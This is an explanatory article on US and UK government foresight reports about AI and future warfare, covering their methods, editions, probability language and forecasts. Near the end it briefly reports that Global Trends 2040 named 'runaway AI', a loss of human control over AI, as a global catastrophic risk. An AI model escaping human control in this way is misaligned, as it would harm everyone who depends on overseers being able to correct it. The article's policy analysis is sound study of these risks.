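# Government strategic foresight reports on artificial intelligence and future warfare

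## What are government foresight reports, and who writes them?

Government foresight reports are public studies in which officials describe how the world might look 15 to 30 years ahead, so that military planners can test their plans against more than one future. Their treatment of artificial intelligence (AI) has changed quickly. *The Future of the Battlefield* (2021), from the US National Intelligence Council, said that lethal weapons could be deciding for themselves what to attack by 2040. *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), from the UK Ministry of Defence, called artificial superintelligence "feasible by 2040" and described people moving from approving a machine's actions, to supervising them, to perhaps having no part in them.

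Both documents look ahead to the same year, one from nineteen years before it and the other from fourteen. Neither contains a prediction. "Possible" and "feasible" are weak claims, and the Ministry appears to have classed the arrival of superintelligence as "high impact, low probability", along with megacities becoming military powers. Still, officials considered a much bigger change in AI worth planners' attention in the later document than in the earlier one.

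### How foresight differs from forecasts and plans

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to test plans. Its main concepts have changed little since the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2003). A trend is a visible pattern of change, such as the rising average age of the British population. A driver is the force behind a trend, such as better healthcare in this example. Later editions use drivers as broad as technology or demographic change. A shock is an unlikely event with very large effects. *Strategic Trends* gave the example of a collapse of the global financial system, five years before the crash of 2008. Authors project the trends forward, work out what they would mean for defence, and add scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures, usually without probabilities.

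Foresight reports are easy to confuse with other official writing, such as forecasts, threat assessments and defence strategies. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that some army will use a thousand cheap drones in one swarm attack by 2030 at 60%, a prediction anyone could check that year. A yearly threat assessment would list who has such swarms now and who is about to get them. A defence strategy would set out ministers' decision to buy jammers. A foresight report would examine what air defence looks like if everyone can afford a swarm, what it looks like if jammers can defeat the swarms, and whether the current plan would work in both cases.

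Some foresight reports state how they differ from predictions and threat assessments. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". In its *Foreword* to *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council explains that it chose long-term, global issues and so gave less space to near-term crises, which are the main subject of threat assessments. A strategy sets out decisions. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Command Plan* says the Royal Navy "will have new ships and missiles" because the government has decided to pay for them.

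Over time, the reports moved further from forecasting. In 2003 the British authors defined "likely" as a 66 to 90% chance. The Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007) defined it as anything above 60%. By 2014, the ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* had dropped the figures, on the grounds that numbers attached to something so uncertain could mislead. That is a fair point about a 30-year horizon, but dropping the figures leaves later readers with much less to check against what happened.

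### Official, but not policy

Nearly every edition carries a disclaimer. The National Intelligence Council presents *Global Trends 2040* as its own perspective, not as the coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies or as US policy. The British editions carry a similar notice, but the head of the armed forces and the Ministry's most senior civil servant recommend the 2024 edition in a signed foreword.

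The Ministry of Defence deliberately keeps the programme independent of its own decisions. It wrote in 2007 that much of the programme's value came from this independence, which it argued kept out lobbying and fashionable ideas. The 2003 team still had access to most of the relevant British intelligence, according to the ministry, and included nothing inconsistent with it.

A sentence in one of these reports is good evidence of what military analysts wanted planners to think about, but poor evidence of what a government believed and worse evidence of what it was going to buy. The reports do feed into policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* of 2018 reprints a judgement by House of Commons researchers that the British series was one of the main contributions to the process behind the UK's 2015 security strategy. Early findings from the 2024 edition went into the government's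 2023 refresh of its foreign and defence policy.

The Ministry of Defence publishes its reports partly to invite criticism and reach more readers. In 2003 it printed a questionnaire in the booklet and asked readers to challenge its findings. The 2024 team wrote at the lowest level of classification so that as many people as possible could use the result. Norman (2016), a member of the British team, listed a less advertised purpose in the slides *Global Strategic Trends Programme*, which was to "be a tool of influence" abroad. Allies who start from the same picture of the future are more likely to write compatible military concepts. But the department expected to classify some of the follow-up papers to the 2018 edition, so outsiders see the general picture and may never see what the Ministry concluded from it.

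### The two main series

*Global Trends* comes from the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence community's body for long-term analysis. The series ran from 1997 to 2021, and the NIC's Strategic Futures Group wrote the last edition. The NIC aimed each edition at policymakers early in a presidential administration, when a new team is drafting its national security strategy, and at the general public. The NIC also worked with outside experts and intelligence analysts to prepare *The Future of the Battlefield*, a companion paper to the last edition.

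The British series, *Global Strategic Trends* (GST), grew out of the UK's 1998 defence review, which called for a longer-term view. The Ministry of Defence commissioned the work in May 2001, and the first workshops opened on 12 September 2001. The Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, a Ministry think tank at Shrivenham in southern England, published the result in March 2003. Most of the named authors were lieutenant colonels or their naval and air force equivalents. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) then took over and produced every edition up to GST 7. According to Norman, it had 70 staff in 2016, split almost evenly between military and civilian, who also wrote the armed forces' doctrine. The team that wrote GST 7 included officers from allied countries and consulted more than 10,000 people. A foresight team in the Military Strategic Headquarters now runs the programme,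 according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design* page.

GST is for the people who develop long-term plans, policies and equipment in the Ministry of Defence and the rest of government, and for the UK's allies. It looks about 30 years ahead because of procurement. The Ministry explained in 2007 that a weapon system can take more than 15 years to design and acquire and then stay in service for another 20 to 30. On those figures, a warship that designers start in 2026 could still be at sea in 2071. It is less clear that a 30-year horizon suits software.

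| Edition | *Global Trends* (US) published | Looks to | *Global Strategic Trends* (UK) published | Looks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1997 | 2010 | 2003 | 2030 |
| 2 | 2000 | 2015 | 2005, limited internal circulation | – |
| 3 | 2004 | 2020 | 2007 | 2036 |
| 4 | 2008 | 2025 | 2010 | 2040 |
| 5 | 2012 | 2030 | 2014 | 2045 |
| 6 | 2017 | 2035 | 2018 | about 2050 |
| 7 | 2021 | 2040 | 2024 | 2055 |

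The horizon of the American reports lengthened from 13 years in the first edition to 19 in the last, while that of the British reports stayed close to 30. The Government Office for Science's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018) gives the British update cycle as four years, but the actual gaps between editions have ranged from two years to six. The longest gap, between 2018 and 2024, covers the period in which AI changed most.

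Official sources contradict each other on the numbering of the early British editions. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) dates the first GST to 2010, which is seven years late. The executive summary of GST 7 calls the 2010 edition the third, but it was the fourth, as its title says: *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (Ministry of Defence, 2010). According to Norman's slides, there was a second edition in 2005 that hardly anyone outside the department saw. Counting only the public editions would make 2010 the third, but it would also make 2018 the fifth, and GST 7 calls 2018 the sixth, as does the 2018 edition's title page. The table follows the title pages and the slides.

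*Future Operating Environments 2040* (FOEs 2040) is one of the shorter-range companions to GST. It is narrower than GST and covers the conditions in which British forces might have to fight. Similar companions followed GST 4 and GST 5, but for GST 6 the Ministry of Defence planned a series of separate studies instead. As a result, the Ministry's *Future Operating Environment 2035*, the companion to GST 5, had no successor until FOEs 2040. The new report tests what each of the five future worlds in GST 7 would mean for defence and keeps what the five have in common. It is written mainly for the people who decide what shape the armed forces should take.

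### AI, autonomy and the human in the loop

AI here means software that does tasks that normally require human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in a photograph or proposing a route past an air defence battery. Most modern AI learns from large numbers of examples, which causes its best-known weakness. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that such systems do well at tightly bounded tasks but go wrong on confusing or unexpected input, which is common on a battlefield.

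Autonomy is how much a machine does without a person, whatever software it runs. The NIC's analysts treated it as an enabling technology rather than a new kind of weapon. In their view, it lets existing vehicles and aircraft run for longer, in more dangerous places, with less human involvement. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. It need not contain modern AI, since some naval guns have been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades. An AI program that sorts satellite photographs for an analyst, by contrast, has no autonomy over any weapon.

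People usually describe the human role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Suppose a drone spots what its software classes as an enemy vehicle. With a human in the loop, the drone attacks only if a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision once the drone is flying. FOEs 2040 also uses the phrase "human-starting-the-loop" without explaining it. The phrase presumably means that a person starts the process and the machine then runs it.

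The distinctions between these positions would be less clear in practice. The Ministry of Defence expects decision cycles to shrink from minutes to seconds, and a supervisor on the loop with two seconds to object would have little real ability to intervene. The person's position also doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, since commanders can put a human in the loop of a very capable machine or leave one out of the loop of a poor one.

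Two more terms concern how capable AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions vary, and FOEs 2040 uses both terms without defining either, even in its glossary. The omission matters because the report's line about 2040 concerns a "further evolution" from AGI to ASI. The report gives a date for that step but not for AGI itself, so a reader cannot tell when AGI is expected or what test would identify it.

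### Why 2022 is the dividing line

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which gave planners a large war between states to study. That November, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. Millions of people who had never knowingly used AI tried it within weeks. Its release gave planners a reason to take general-purpose AI seriously as a near-term prospect.

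The British Ministry of Defence described the first of these changes itself. It said that when GST 6 came out in 2018, many people thought rivalry between states would stay below the level of armed conflict because the world economy tied them too closely together to risk a war. GST 7 treats full-scale conflict with worldwide effects as plausible, and lists the war in Ukraine among the recent shocks, along with the pandemic and disruption from new technology.

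The year is also a convenient dividing line because neither series has an edition from 2022 or 2023. *Global Trends 2040* and GST 6 came out before it, and GST 7 and FOEs 2040 came out after it. However, some of the material in GST 7 predates both events, because its team was already interviewing people by video during the Covid lockdowns.

The effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT are harder to separate, because the two events came nine months apart and every later edition follows both. A new interest in cheap massed weapons probably owes more to Ukraine, and talk of superintelligence probably owes more to ChatGPT and its successors. Other passages could come from either. The Ministry of Defence suggests that by 2040 military units may rely on AI to keep operating, semi-independently or fully independently, when their communications fail. This may reflect how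 Russian and Ukrainian jammers cut drones off from their pilots, or a belief that AI had improved enough to take over. Very likely it reflects both, but the text doesn't show how much of each.

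## How do the authors consult experts and turn their views into findings?

Readers can rarely trace a sentence in these reports to the person or event behind it, but the method notes and acknowledgements show how the teams worked. The procedure is much the same in both countries. A small team of officials rereads the previous editions, commissions papers, talks to a large number of people, and sorts what it has learned into trends and possible futures. All the sorting techniques, including those that produce impressive charts, take people's judgements as their input, so the findings depend a good deal on whom the teams asked.

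### How the British team made GST 7

DCDC's Futures Team divided the world into nine regions and five "shared spaces": the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace. For each topic, a group within the team gathered statistics, ran workshops inside and outside the Ministry, and looked for trends.

The team then re-examined the regional trends using what it called a systems framework. The framework has three subsystems (society, the economy and the environment), each with its own parts. The economy, for instance, covers finance, trade, goods and services, and labour, resources and capital. GST 7 also has three "ring roads", subjects that run between the subsystems and connect everything else: the future world order, information and technology, and conflict and security.

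Suppose the East Asia group notices that factories there are automating quickly. An analyst using the framework would ask how this affects jobs and family life, then wages and trade, then demand for power and metals, and finally armies. If other regional groups have noticed the same trend, it becomes a candidate for the global list. The framework helps analysts consider effects they might have missed, but it doesn't provide estimates of their size or timing.

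The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its consultation included more than 10,000 people "engaged", 47 academic institutions, over 60 research papers, and visits to 40 countries, some of them virtual. Officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden worked on the team. The Ministry doesn't define "engaged", so the 10,000 could include anyone from people who wrote commissioned papers to people who answered a survey.

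The research papers are easier to examine, because the bibliography lists 40 of them. DCDC's postgraduate interns wrote 16. Universities, think tanks such as Chatham House and RAND Europe, the Met Office (the national weather and climate service) and the Ministry's scientists wrote most of the others. Four papers are dated 2023 and the rest 2022 or earlier, so nearly all of the listed research came before ChatGPT or within weeks of its release. None has AI in its title. The closest are probably a 2021 paper on the future of work and a 2023 survey of advances in information technology. At least 20 more papers are missing from the list, and some may deal with AI directly.

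The team's other techniques included causal loop analysis, in which analysts draw arrows from causes to effects and look for loops. For example, drought raises food prices, high prices cause riots, riots disrupt farming, and food prices rise again. The team also ran an AI-based literature review and had approval to test large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The Ministry of Defence says team members always cross-checked the results, but it does not name the models or the tasks.

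Before publication, the team asked specialists to test the logic of its findings and the quality of the evidence, especially on emerging technology. It then searched for contradictions and deliberately kept some of them. The published report has five pairs of opposed trends, such as cooperation and confrontation, that the authors expect to continue side by side. It also has six drivers, 22 underlying trends and what the Ministry of Defence describes as five hypothetical pathways into a future world order.

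### How the British method grew

The early editions were smaller undertakings. The table leaves out the first, second and fourth, whose authors left less behind about their methods.

| Edition | Research | Consultation | How the authors handled uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GST 3 (2007) | Over a year's work; more than 500 possible outcomes in five "dimensions" | Experts inside and outside government; a survey of a largely non-Western group | Percentages attached to words such as "likely" |
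| GST 5 (2014) | Essays on nearly 30 topics | Draft sections sent out for comment; visits to 11 countries | Alternative outcomes and shocks, without percentages |
| GST 6 (2018) | 42 topics; over 70 papers from 42 institutions | An online survey; workshops and seminars with partners in over 40 countries | Four future worlds; a chart of impact and uncertainty |
| GST 7 (2024) | Over 60 papers | More than 10,000 people; 47 academic institutions; visits to 40 countries | Five future worlds; a similar chart |

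Each new edition starts from the earlier ones. For GST 5, the Ministry of Defence mapped the themes, trends and drivers of the first four editions to see which had lasted and which contradicted each other. Norman reproduces a map of this kind, on which analysts had copied out dozens of old claims, noted which editions they came from, and added questions. The questions include "Work in what way?", next to the claim that terrorism is unlikely to work, and "So what about the other 86%?", next to the estimate that the Arctic holds 14% of the world's undiscovered oil.

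The choice of headings also shapes what the team finds. GST 4 used a standard list of headings known as STEEP (social, technological, economic, environmental and political). The GST 5 team replaced it with 13 clusters of closely linked trends and dropped the technology chapter. The team explained that it would discuss technology wherever it arose because the subject was so important. The closest thing to a chapter on AI was "Automation and work". GST 7 gave information and technology a chapter again.

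GST 6 had the most elaborate way of choosing topics. In early 2016, the team began by searching for the subjects on which researchers had published most since the previous edition. It then ran the online survey and held a workshop where people from universities, government, industry and charities settled on 39 topics. Three more came up during the research. A separate DCDC group acted as a "red team" and challenged the work, looking for bad logic and weak evidence. The Ministry of Defence added the four future worlds after readers complained that a report built on trends gave too linear a picture.

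### Scoring the trends

The GST 7 team ended their research with 22 trends and needed to show which mattered most. They first used a chart with one axis for a trend's likely impact on global security and another for how uncertain people are about its outcome. Trends that are high on both axes deserve close attention. Global population ageing would presumably be low on uncertainty, because most of the old people of 2055 are alive now.

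The positions on the 2024 chart come from the team's own analysis and from DCDC's network of foresight practitioners, and the Ministry calls them subjective. The 2018 version plotted 16 broad issues, including "harnessing artificial intelligence", and used larger dots for issues on which the assessors disagreed more. A planner could therefore distinguish an issue that everyone rated as moderately important from one that half the assessors thought vital and half thought trivial. The published explanation of the 2024 chart doesn't mention a measure of disagreement.

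Cross-impact analysis is meant to identify trends that seem minor by themselves but matter because they affect other trends. Experts list the trends along the side and top of a grid, then score how strongly each one influences every other. With 22 trends, this gives 462 scores. The Ministry's published figure shows medium influence as thin lines and high influence as thick lines, but leaves out the weaker links and the scores. The team concluded that almost all the trends influence each other to some degree, though this is probably true of any 22 trends scored on that scale.

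The smaller grid below makes the method easier to follow. Its three trends are shortened from GST 7: societies' growing dependence on automation and AI, the competition for a technological edge, and the rising demand for energy and natural resources. The scores are invented and run from 0 (no influence) to 3 (strong influence).

| Influence of the trend below on the trend to the right | AI dependence | Technology rivalry | Energy demand | Total given |
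|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dependence | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Technology rivalry | 3 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Energy demand | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| **Total received** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Technology rivalry gives 5 points of influence and receives 2, so on these scores it drives the other two trends. Energy demand gives 2 and receives 5, so it is mostly a result of the others. AI dependence gives 4 and receives 4, so it passes on influence it receives from the other trends.

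The GST 7 team chose this method because the grid also shows indirect effects. Rivalry has only a moderate direct influence on energy demand (2), but it strongly increases AI dependence (3), which in turn strongly increases energy demand (3). A common way to score such a route is to multiply its steps, which here gives 9, the highest possible score. The reverse route, from energy demand through AI dependence to rivalry, scores only 1. An official worried about electricity supplies would therefore have reason to monitor the technology race.

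Suppose that a new expert joins the group and persuades the others that companies would automate regardless of what their rivals did. The score for rivalry's influence on AI dependence then falls from 3 to 1, rivalry's total falls from 5 to 3, and AI dependence becomes the strongest driver. A single change would matter less in a grid of 462 scores, but experts with similar backgrounds could easily share a mistake that affects dozens of scores.

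The scores in the grid also don't depend on time. They would be the same whether societies came to rely on AI by 2030 or by 2055, so they can't be used to work out a date. Other versions of cross-impact analysis estimate how much one event would change the probability of another, and those can include dates. The published GST 7 figure shows only influence, so a defence planner can use it to decide what to watch but would need another source to decide how soon to act.

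### How the Americans made Global Trends 2040

The American series at first drew on a narrower group of experts. For the 1997 edition, the NIC relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence agencies and on conferences that included some outside experts. By the 2004 edition it was holding seminars on several continents, and for the 2017 edition its staff visited about 35 countries and heard from some 2,500 people. Gale (2021), in *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report*, recalls the series being taken to South by Southwest, a large music, film and technology festival in Texas, in 2015. No edition came out that year, so this must have been an early presentation of the 2017 edition. Gale found the release of the 2021 edition much more muted, and the pandemic may have been part of the reason.

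According to the foreword of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the authors develop a new method for each edition. For this edition, they first reviewed the earlier ones for lessons. They then consulted widely, collected data and commissioned research, wrote an outline and a draft, and revised the draft after comments from inside and outside government. They spoke to secondary school pupils in Washington, civil society groups in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America, partly to find their own blind spots.

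The National Intelligence Council (NIC) names the contributors to *Global Trends 2040* in the report's acknowledgements. John Ikenberry, a Princeton professor of international relations, helped lead workshops on the main questions and advised the team through three years of research. The NIC thanks 38 other scholars for their part in this work, most of them also specialists in international politics, such as John Mearsheimer and Robert Jervis. The State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of workshops and exchanges. Fourteen organisations, including RAND, the Brookings Institution and the forecasting company Oxford Economics, carried out research and wrote assessments. A professor at Indiana University recruited 17 regional experts to write five-year and 20-year outlooks.

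The US government contractors SAIC, Leidos and Centra Technologies organised much of the rest. They provided conference support and ran simulations, scenario exercises and workshops on the main uncertainties. Participants in such exercises usually play governments or companies and respond to events as an organiser introduces them. Because they react to one another, they may do things that no single author would have thought of. The NIC hasn't described what happened in these exercises, so outsiders can't tell which findings came from them.

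The authors arranged the results by how confident they felt. The first part of the report covers four "structural forces" that they thought they could project with reasonable confidence: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The second covers how people, states and the international system might respond, which they considered less certain because it depends on human choices. The third combines several key uncertainties into five scenarios, including one in which the United States leads a revival of democracy and another in which the world splits into self-sufficient blocs.

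Technology looks out of place in the first group because nobody could count the AI systems of 2040 in advance, as demographers could count most of the adults. When the NIC published its report in March 2021, nearly everyone who would be over 20 in 2040 had already been born, though demographers could still be wrong about wars and migration.

### Good bets and probable bets

FOEs 2040 uses a simpler method than either main series. The Ministry of Defence began with a horizon scan, a systematic search for early signs of change, and held workshops with people from defence and from science and technology organisations. It then tested the results against the five future worlds in GST 7 and sorted them into three kinds of bet.

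A "good bet" is a feature that appears in all the futures the team examined, and the Ministry advises the people who design the armed forces to address it directly. Two examples are that technological superiority will be hard to maintain and that AI will increasingly become a core part of military decision-making. A "probable bet" appears in many of the futures and has a noticeable effect, so planners would be prudent to prepare for it. The Ministry seems to include two developments in this category: states ceding power to companies, and quantum computers intercepting messages in real time.

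A "high impact, low probability" bet is an unlikely development that would have profound consequences. Planners should either write a contingency plan for it or consciously accept the risk of having none. General war in space and artificial superintelligence appear to belong in this category, as does a future in which countries respect established international law and agree on rules for new technology.

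The sorting helps with decisions about spending. If heavier jamming of radio signals appears in all five worlds, money spent on resisting it is unlikely to be wasted. But the number of worlds in which something happens doesn't measure its probability. DCDC wrote the five worlds as illustrations and gave them no odds, and any assumption it built into all five will look like a sound basis for spending whether or not it is true. "Probable" is also a confusing label for something that appears in "many" of the worlds, since one very likely world could easily be more probable than three far-fetched ones combined. Only the third label rests on a judgement of likelihood, and the Ministry doesn't say what it counts as a low probability. A 1% chance of superintelligence by 2040 would call for far less preparation than a 15% chance.

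### What "likely" means

The standard way for intelligence analysts to avoid this sort of vagueness is estimative language. The American and British governments both tie certain words to ranges of probability, so that a minister who reads "likely" knows roughly what the analyst meant. The American scale comes from a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and the British one from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

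| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

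The gaps in the British scale are deliberate, because nobody can really tell a 76% chance from a 79% one. The American directive also requires analysts to distinguish probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair die has only a one in six chance of landing on a six.

The foresight reports have never fitted these scales well. In GST 3 (2007), the Ministry of Defence used its own scale, with the terms printed in bold italics throughout the text. "Will" meant more than 95%, "likely" more than 60%, "may" more than 10%, and "unlikely" less than 10%. "May" could therefore mean any chance between 10% and 60%. "Unlikely" is even easier to misread, because American analysts now use it for a chance of 20 to 45%. The scale also put probability and confidence in the same table, pairing "high" confidence with "likely"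 and "low" with "unlikely", as though an analyst could never be sure that something was improbable.

In 2014 the British authors stopped attaching percentages to words such as "likely" and "almost certainly", but they kept using the words often in GST 5 and its successors. The GST 7 team wrote that the balance of power "will almost certainly change" and stated all 22 trends with a plain "will". The glossary of GST 7 covers only acronyms and organisations, and that of FOEs 2040 only abbreviations, so readers cannot tell from either whether "likely" means 55 to 75% or simply that the authors expected it.

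It is less clear whether the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) follows the American scale. The authors work for the intelligence community, and they promise in the foreword to apply the fundamentals of its analytic tradecraft, including proper caveats. But they also warn that the report is more speculative than most intelligence assessments, and the table of contents lists no key to the terms. Some sentences also make little sense if the scale applies. The executive summary says that the physical effects of climate change are "likely to intensify" over the next two decades. On the scale, that would leave at least a 20% chance that they won't, and it is hard to believe that anyone at the NIC thought so.

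It seems safest to read "likely" in all these reports as ordinary English.

### Did anyone ask the AI developers?

The published lists for GST 6, GST 7, FOEs 2040 and *Global Trends 2040* include nobody from a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and no organisation devoted to AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. How much can be concluded from this varies by list.

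The GST 7 list is the most informative. Those thanked include three people from Microsoft, which builds AI products and was by then OpenAI's main investor, but the list gives no job titles, so they may have advised on cybersecurity or cloud computing instead. The other companies include Shell, Lockheed Martin Space, PwC and Reaction Engines, a British firm that was developing engines for very fast aircraft. The list also names six Met Office scientists. The imbalance between climate and AI expertise was greater in 2018, when the GST 6 bibliography included nine papers from the Met Office and just one paper with AI in its title, a study of its strategic implications by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The Ministry evidently knew how to consult climate scientists, and had the Met Office to call on. Since 2017 Britain has also had a national institute for data science and AI, the Alan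 Turing Institute, whose work includes defence and security, but it appears in neither list.

These lists are far from complete. The list in GST 7 has fewer than a hundred entries, although more than 10,000 people were engaged, and the authors apologise for not having space to name everyone. Some entries are also very broad. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is on the list, and staff at its AI Safety Institute (founded in November 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute) could have commented on drafts. Similarly, "University of Oxford" in the GST 6 list might refer to a conversation with one of the AI-risk researchers who worked there at the time. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, certainly employs people who understand AI, but neither it nor the rest of the intelligence community will name any who took part.

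In FOEs 2040, the Ministry thanks only official bodies: the armed forces, British intelligence, government scientists, NATO's Allied Command Transformation, and defence organisations in allied and partner countries. It names no company, university or individual. This is odd for a document that discusses the move from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, but the list is again only partial, and defence scientists may have passed on what they had heard from industry.

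The NIC's list contains well over a hundred names, nearly all without an employer. At least one person on it, Jason Matheny, had a background in AI risk. Matheny, who reviewed early drafts and outlines, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and in 2019 founded a Georgetown University centre that studies AI and national security. James Manyika, who also contributed, was then at the consultancy McKinsey and moved to Google the following year. DJ Patil had been the US government's chief data scientist. The NIC therefore heard from people who knew the field, but the list doesn't show how much of the discussion was about AI or whether the advice changed the report.

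DCDC and the NIC also consulted each other. DCDC thanked the NIC in its 2018 report, and the NIC thanked DCDC in its 2021 report. Both have at some point drawn on RAND, Chatham House, the OECD and the Singapore government's foresight centre. So when the British and American reports agree about the future of AI in war, they don't count as two independent opinions.

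## What did Global Trends say about AI and war before 2022?

The first edition of *Global Trends*, which the NIC published in 1997, did not mention AI. The seventh and last edition, published in 2021, listed AI decision-making among the things that could push major powers into war. Between the two, the NIC became much more specific about what AI might do in battle, but not about how capable AI would become.

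### The first six editions

In *Global Trends 2010* (1997), the NIC expected military technology to keep developing along two lines, information technology and precision-guided munitions (bombs and missiles that steer themselves onto a target). Nothing in the edition concerns AI, robots or automation, although AI had been in the news. IBM's Deep Blue computer had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, six months before the public version came out in November 1997.

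*Global Trends 2010* expected that no country would match American technology on the battlefield before 2010, and that weaker opponents would therefore avoid open battle and turn to terrorism or to chemical and biological weapons. It also said that sharp breaks with the past are rare and that it focused on "evolutionary change", but that many small changes can add up to a large one. This was a sensible approach to most subjects over a 13-year horizon, but it left little room for a technology that armies had barely begun to use.

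The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) gave far more weight to science and technology. It concentrated on information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). AI was not one of its headings. It listed drones, along with missiles and smuggling, as ways to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

The 2000 edition is more useful for understanding why it is hard to predict when a military technology will come into use. Defence spending outside the United States had fallen by about half since the late 1980s, while the number of promising technologies had grown. The report concluded that nobody could forecast accurately which of them future opponents would field. That would often depend on which technology got the "political backing and resources" to reach the troops, rather than on which had the greatest military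 potential. By this reasoning, an analyst in 2000 who knew what AI would be able to do in 2015 still wouldn't have known which armies would have bought it. The report also noted that civilian research was already driving military technology in many countries. This turned out to be true of AI, since much of the image recognition that military drones now use began in universities and internet companies.

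In the third edition, the National Intelligence Council (NIC, 2004) put its chapter on the technology revolution in a part about the contradictions of globalisation, next to a chapter on social inequality. By 2008 the NIC listed AI and robotics among the advances changing how armies fight. In 2012 it expected armed forces to use more robots, partly to keep soldiers out of danger and partly to make do with fewer soldiers.

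In the 2017 edition, the NIC treated AI mainly as an economic problem. It warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. Workers would lose their jobs, and poor countries might lose their usual route to becoming richer, making cheap goods for export. On war, the NIC expected more attacks on the systems that societies depend on, with long-range precision weapons, hacking and robots allowing attackers to strike from far away. The economic and military problems had a common source, since software that recognises parcels on a conveyor belt can also be trained to recognise lorries on a road.

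### What Global Trends 2040 said about AI in war

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) gave AI its own section in *Global Trends 2040* (2021), after consulting what it called technology leaders. It expected AI to affect almost every part of life by 2040, from medical care to crop yields. Its short paragraph on warfare said that countries that build AI into their military systems "will" gain strong advantages, which was firmer than the "may" or "is likely to" it often used elsewhere. AI would improve existing weapons and defences, including defences against hacking. The NIC thought techniques for confusing an enemy's AI were also likely to emerge. For example, a crew might paint a pattern on a tank that makes recognition software classify it as a bus.

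The chapter on international affairs contains a longer argument about the speed of war. As cheap sensors collect more information, many militaries will probably struggle to make sense of it without AI. Weapons are getting faster too. Fighting between states is therefore likely to escalate more quickly and with less warning. Commanders will have less time to respond, which puts pressure on them to delegate decisions or even automate some of them. The NIC concluded that the extra speed would raise the risk of miscalculation and of a full-scale war that nobody intended.

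Suppose a warship's sensors detect what may be an incoming missile during a tense week between two navies. If the captain has twenty minutes to decide, he or she can call headquarters, check another radar and discover that the object is a weather balloon, but ninety seconds only leaves time to trust the ship's software or ignore it. If the other navy also relies on software, its ships may treat the captain's response as an attack.

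This argument doesn't depend on AI being especially capable, since a poor system that commanders feel forced to trust would be more dangerous than a good one. It does assume that states can't agree to slow down, and the NIC gave reasons to expect this. Governments define AI differently, the same software has civilian and military uses, and private companies, many of them international, develop most of it. An inspector would also find it much harder to tell whether a drone's software allowed it to fire by itself than to count missile silos. The NIC classed AI among the areas where international norms were at an early stage and future agreement was unclear. It thought states might have stronger incentives to agree after a crisis that showed the dangers of unrestrained weapons development.

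The NIC also suggested that AI-guided delivery vehicles might let a single terrorist strike dozens of targets in one incident. It expected propagandists to use AI to tailor messages to large audiences, predict how people would react, and adjust the messages almost immediately.

*Global Trends 2040* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) only briefly. The NIC described a range from narrow AI, which solves specific problems, to AGI, a future system that may "match or exceed" a person's understanding and capacity to learn. A chart covering 1970 to 2060 gives aircraft autopilots, spam filters and facial recognition as examples of narrow AI. Beside AGI, the NIC noted that its "emergence and capability are unclear". This fairly reflected expert opinion in 2021, when forecasts ranged from a few years to never. But the NIC didn't consider what AGI would mean for war if it arrived before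 2040. The term doesn't appear in the paragraph on warfare, the account of conflict between states or the five scenarios.

Elsewhere in its technology chapter, *Global Trends 2040* lists "runaway AI" as a threat that could damage life on a global scale, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. (It calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people.) It describes such events as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommends working out in advance how to reduce the risk. An official American body thus publicly named loss of control over AI as an existential risk twenty months before ChatGPT's release. However, the report doesn't explain how AI might run away, whether it would have to be AGI, or whether a military race would make this more likely.

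### Hardware, software and users

The companion paper, *The Future of the Battlefield*, covers the same twenty years in more detail. The National Intelligence Council limited it to how states and other groups are likely to fight, leaving out most of the reasons they might. The paper divides the subject into hardware (weapons and technologies), software (doctrine and training, or the ways people use the hardware) and users (the states, companies and armed groups that do the fighting). These labels are a little confusing in a discussion of AI, because an AI program counts as hardware.

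The NIC explained the division with a historical example. In 1919 it would have been easy to predict that the next great war would involve tanks, aircraft, aircraft carriers and submarines, since all of them already existed, but much harder to predict how each country would use them and which would matter most. In 1940, France had at least as many tanks as Germany and still lost in six weeks, partly because the Germans concentrated theirs and linked them by radio. Observers of military AI today may likewise be able to list the machines but not predict whose way of using them will work.

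The hardware falls into four areas.

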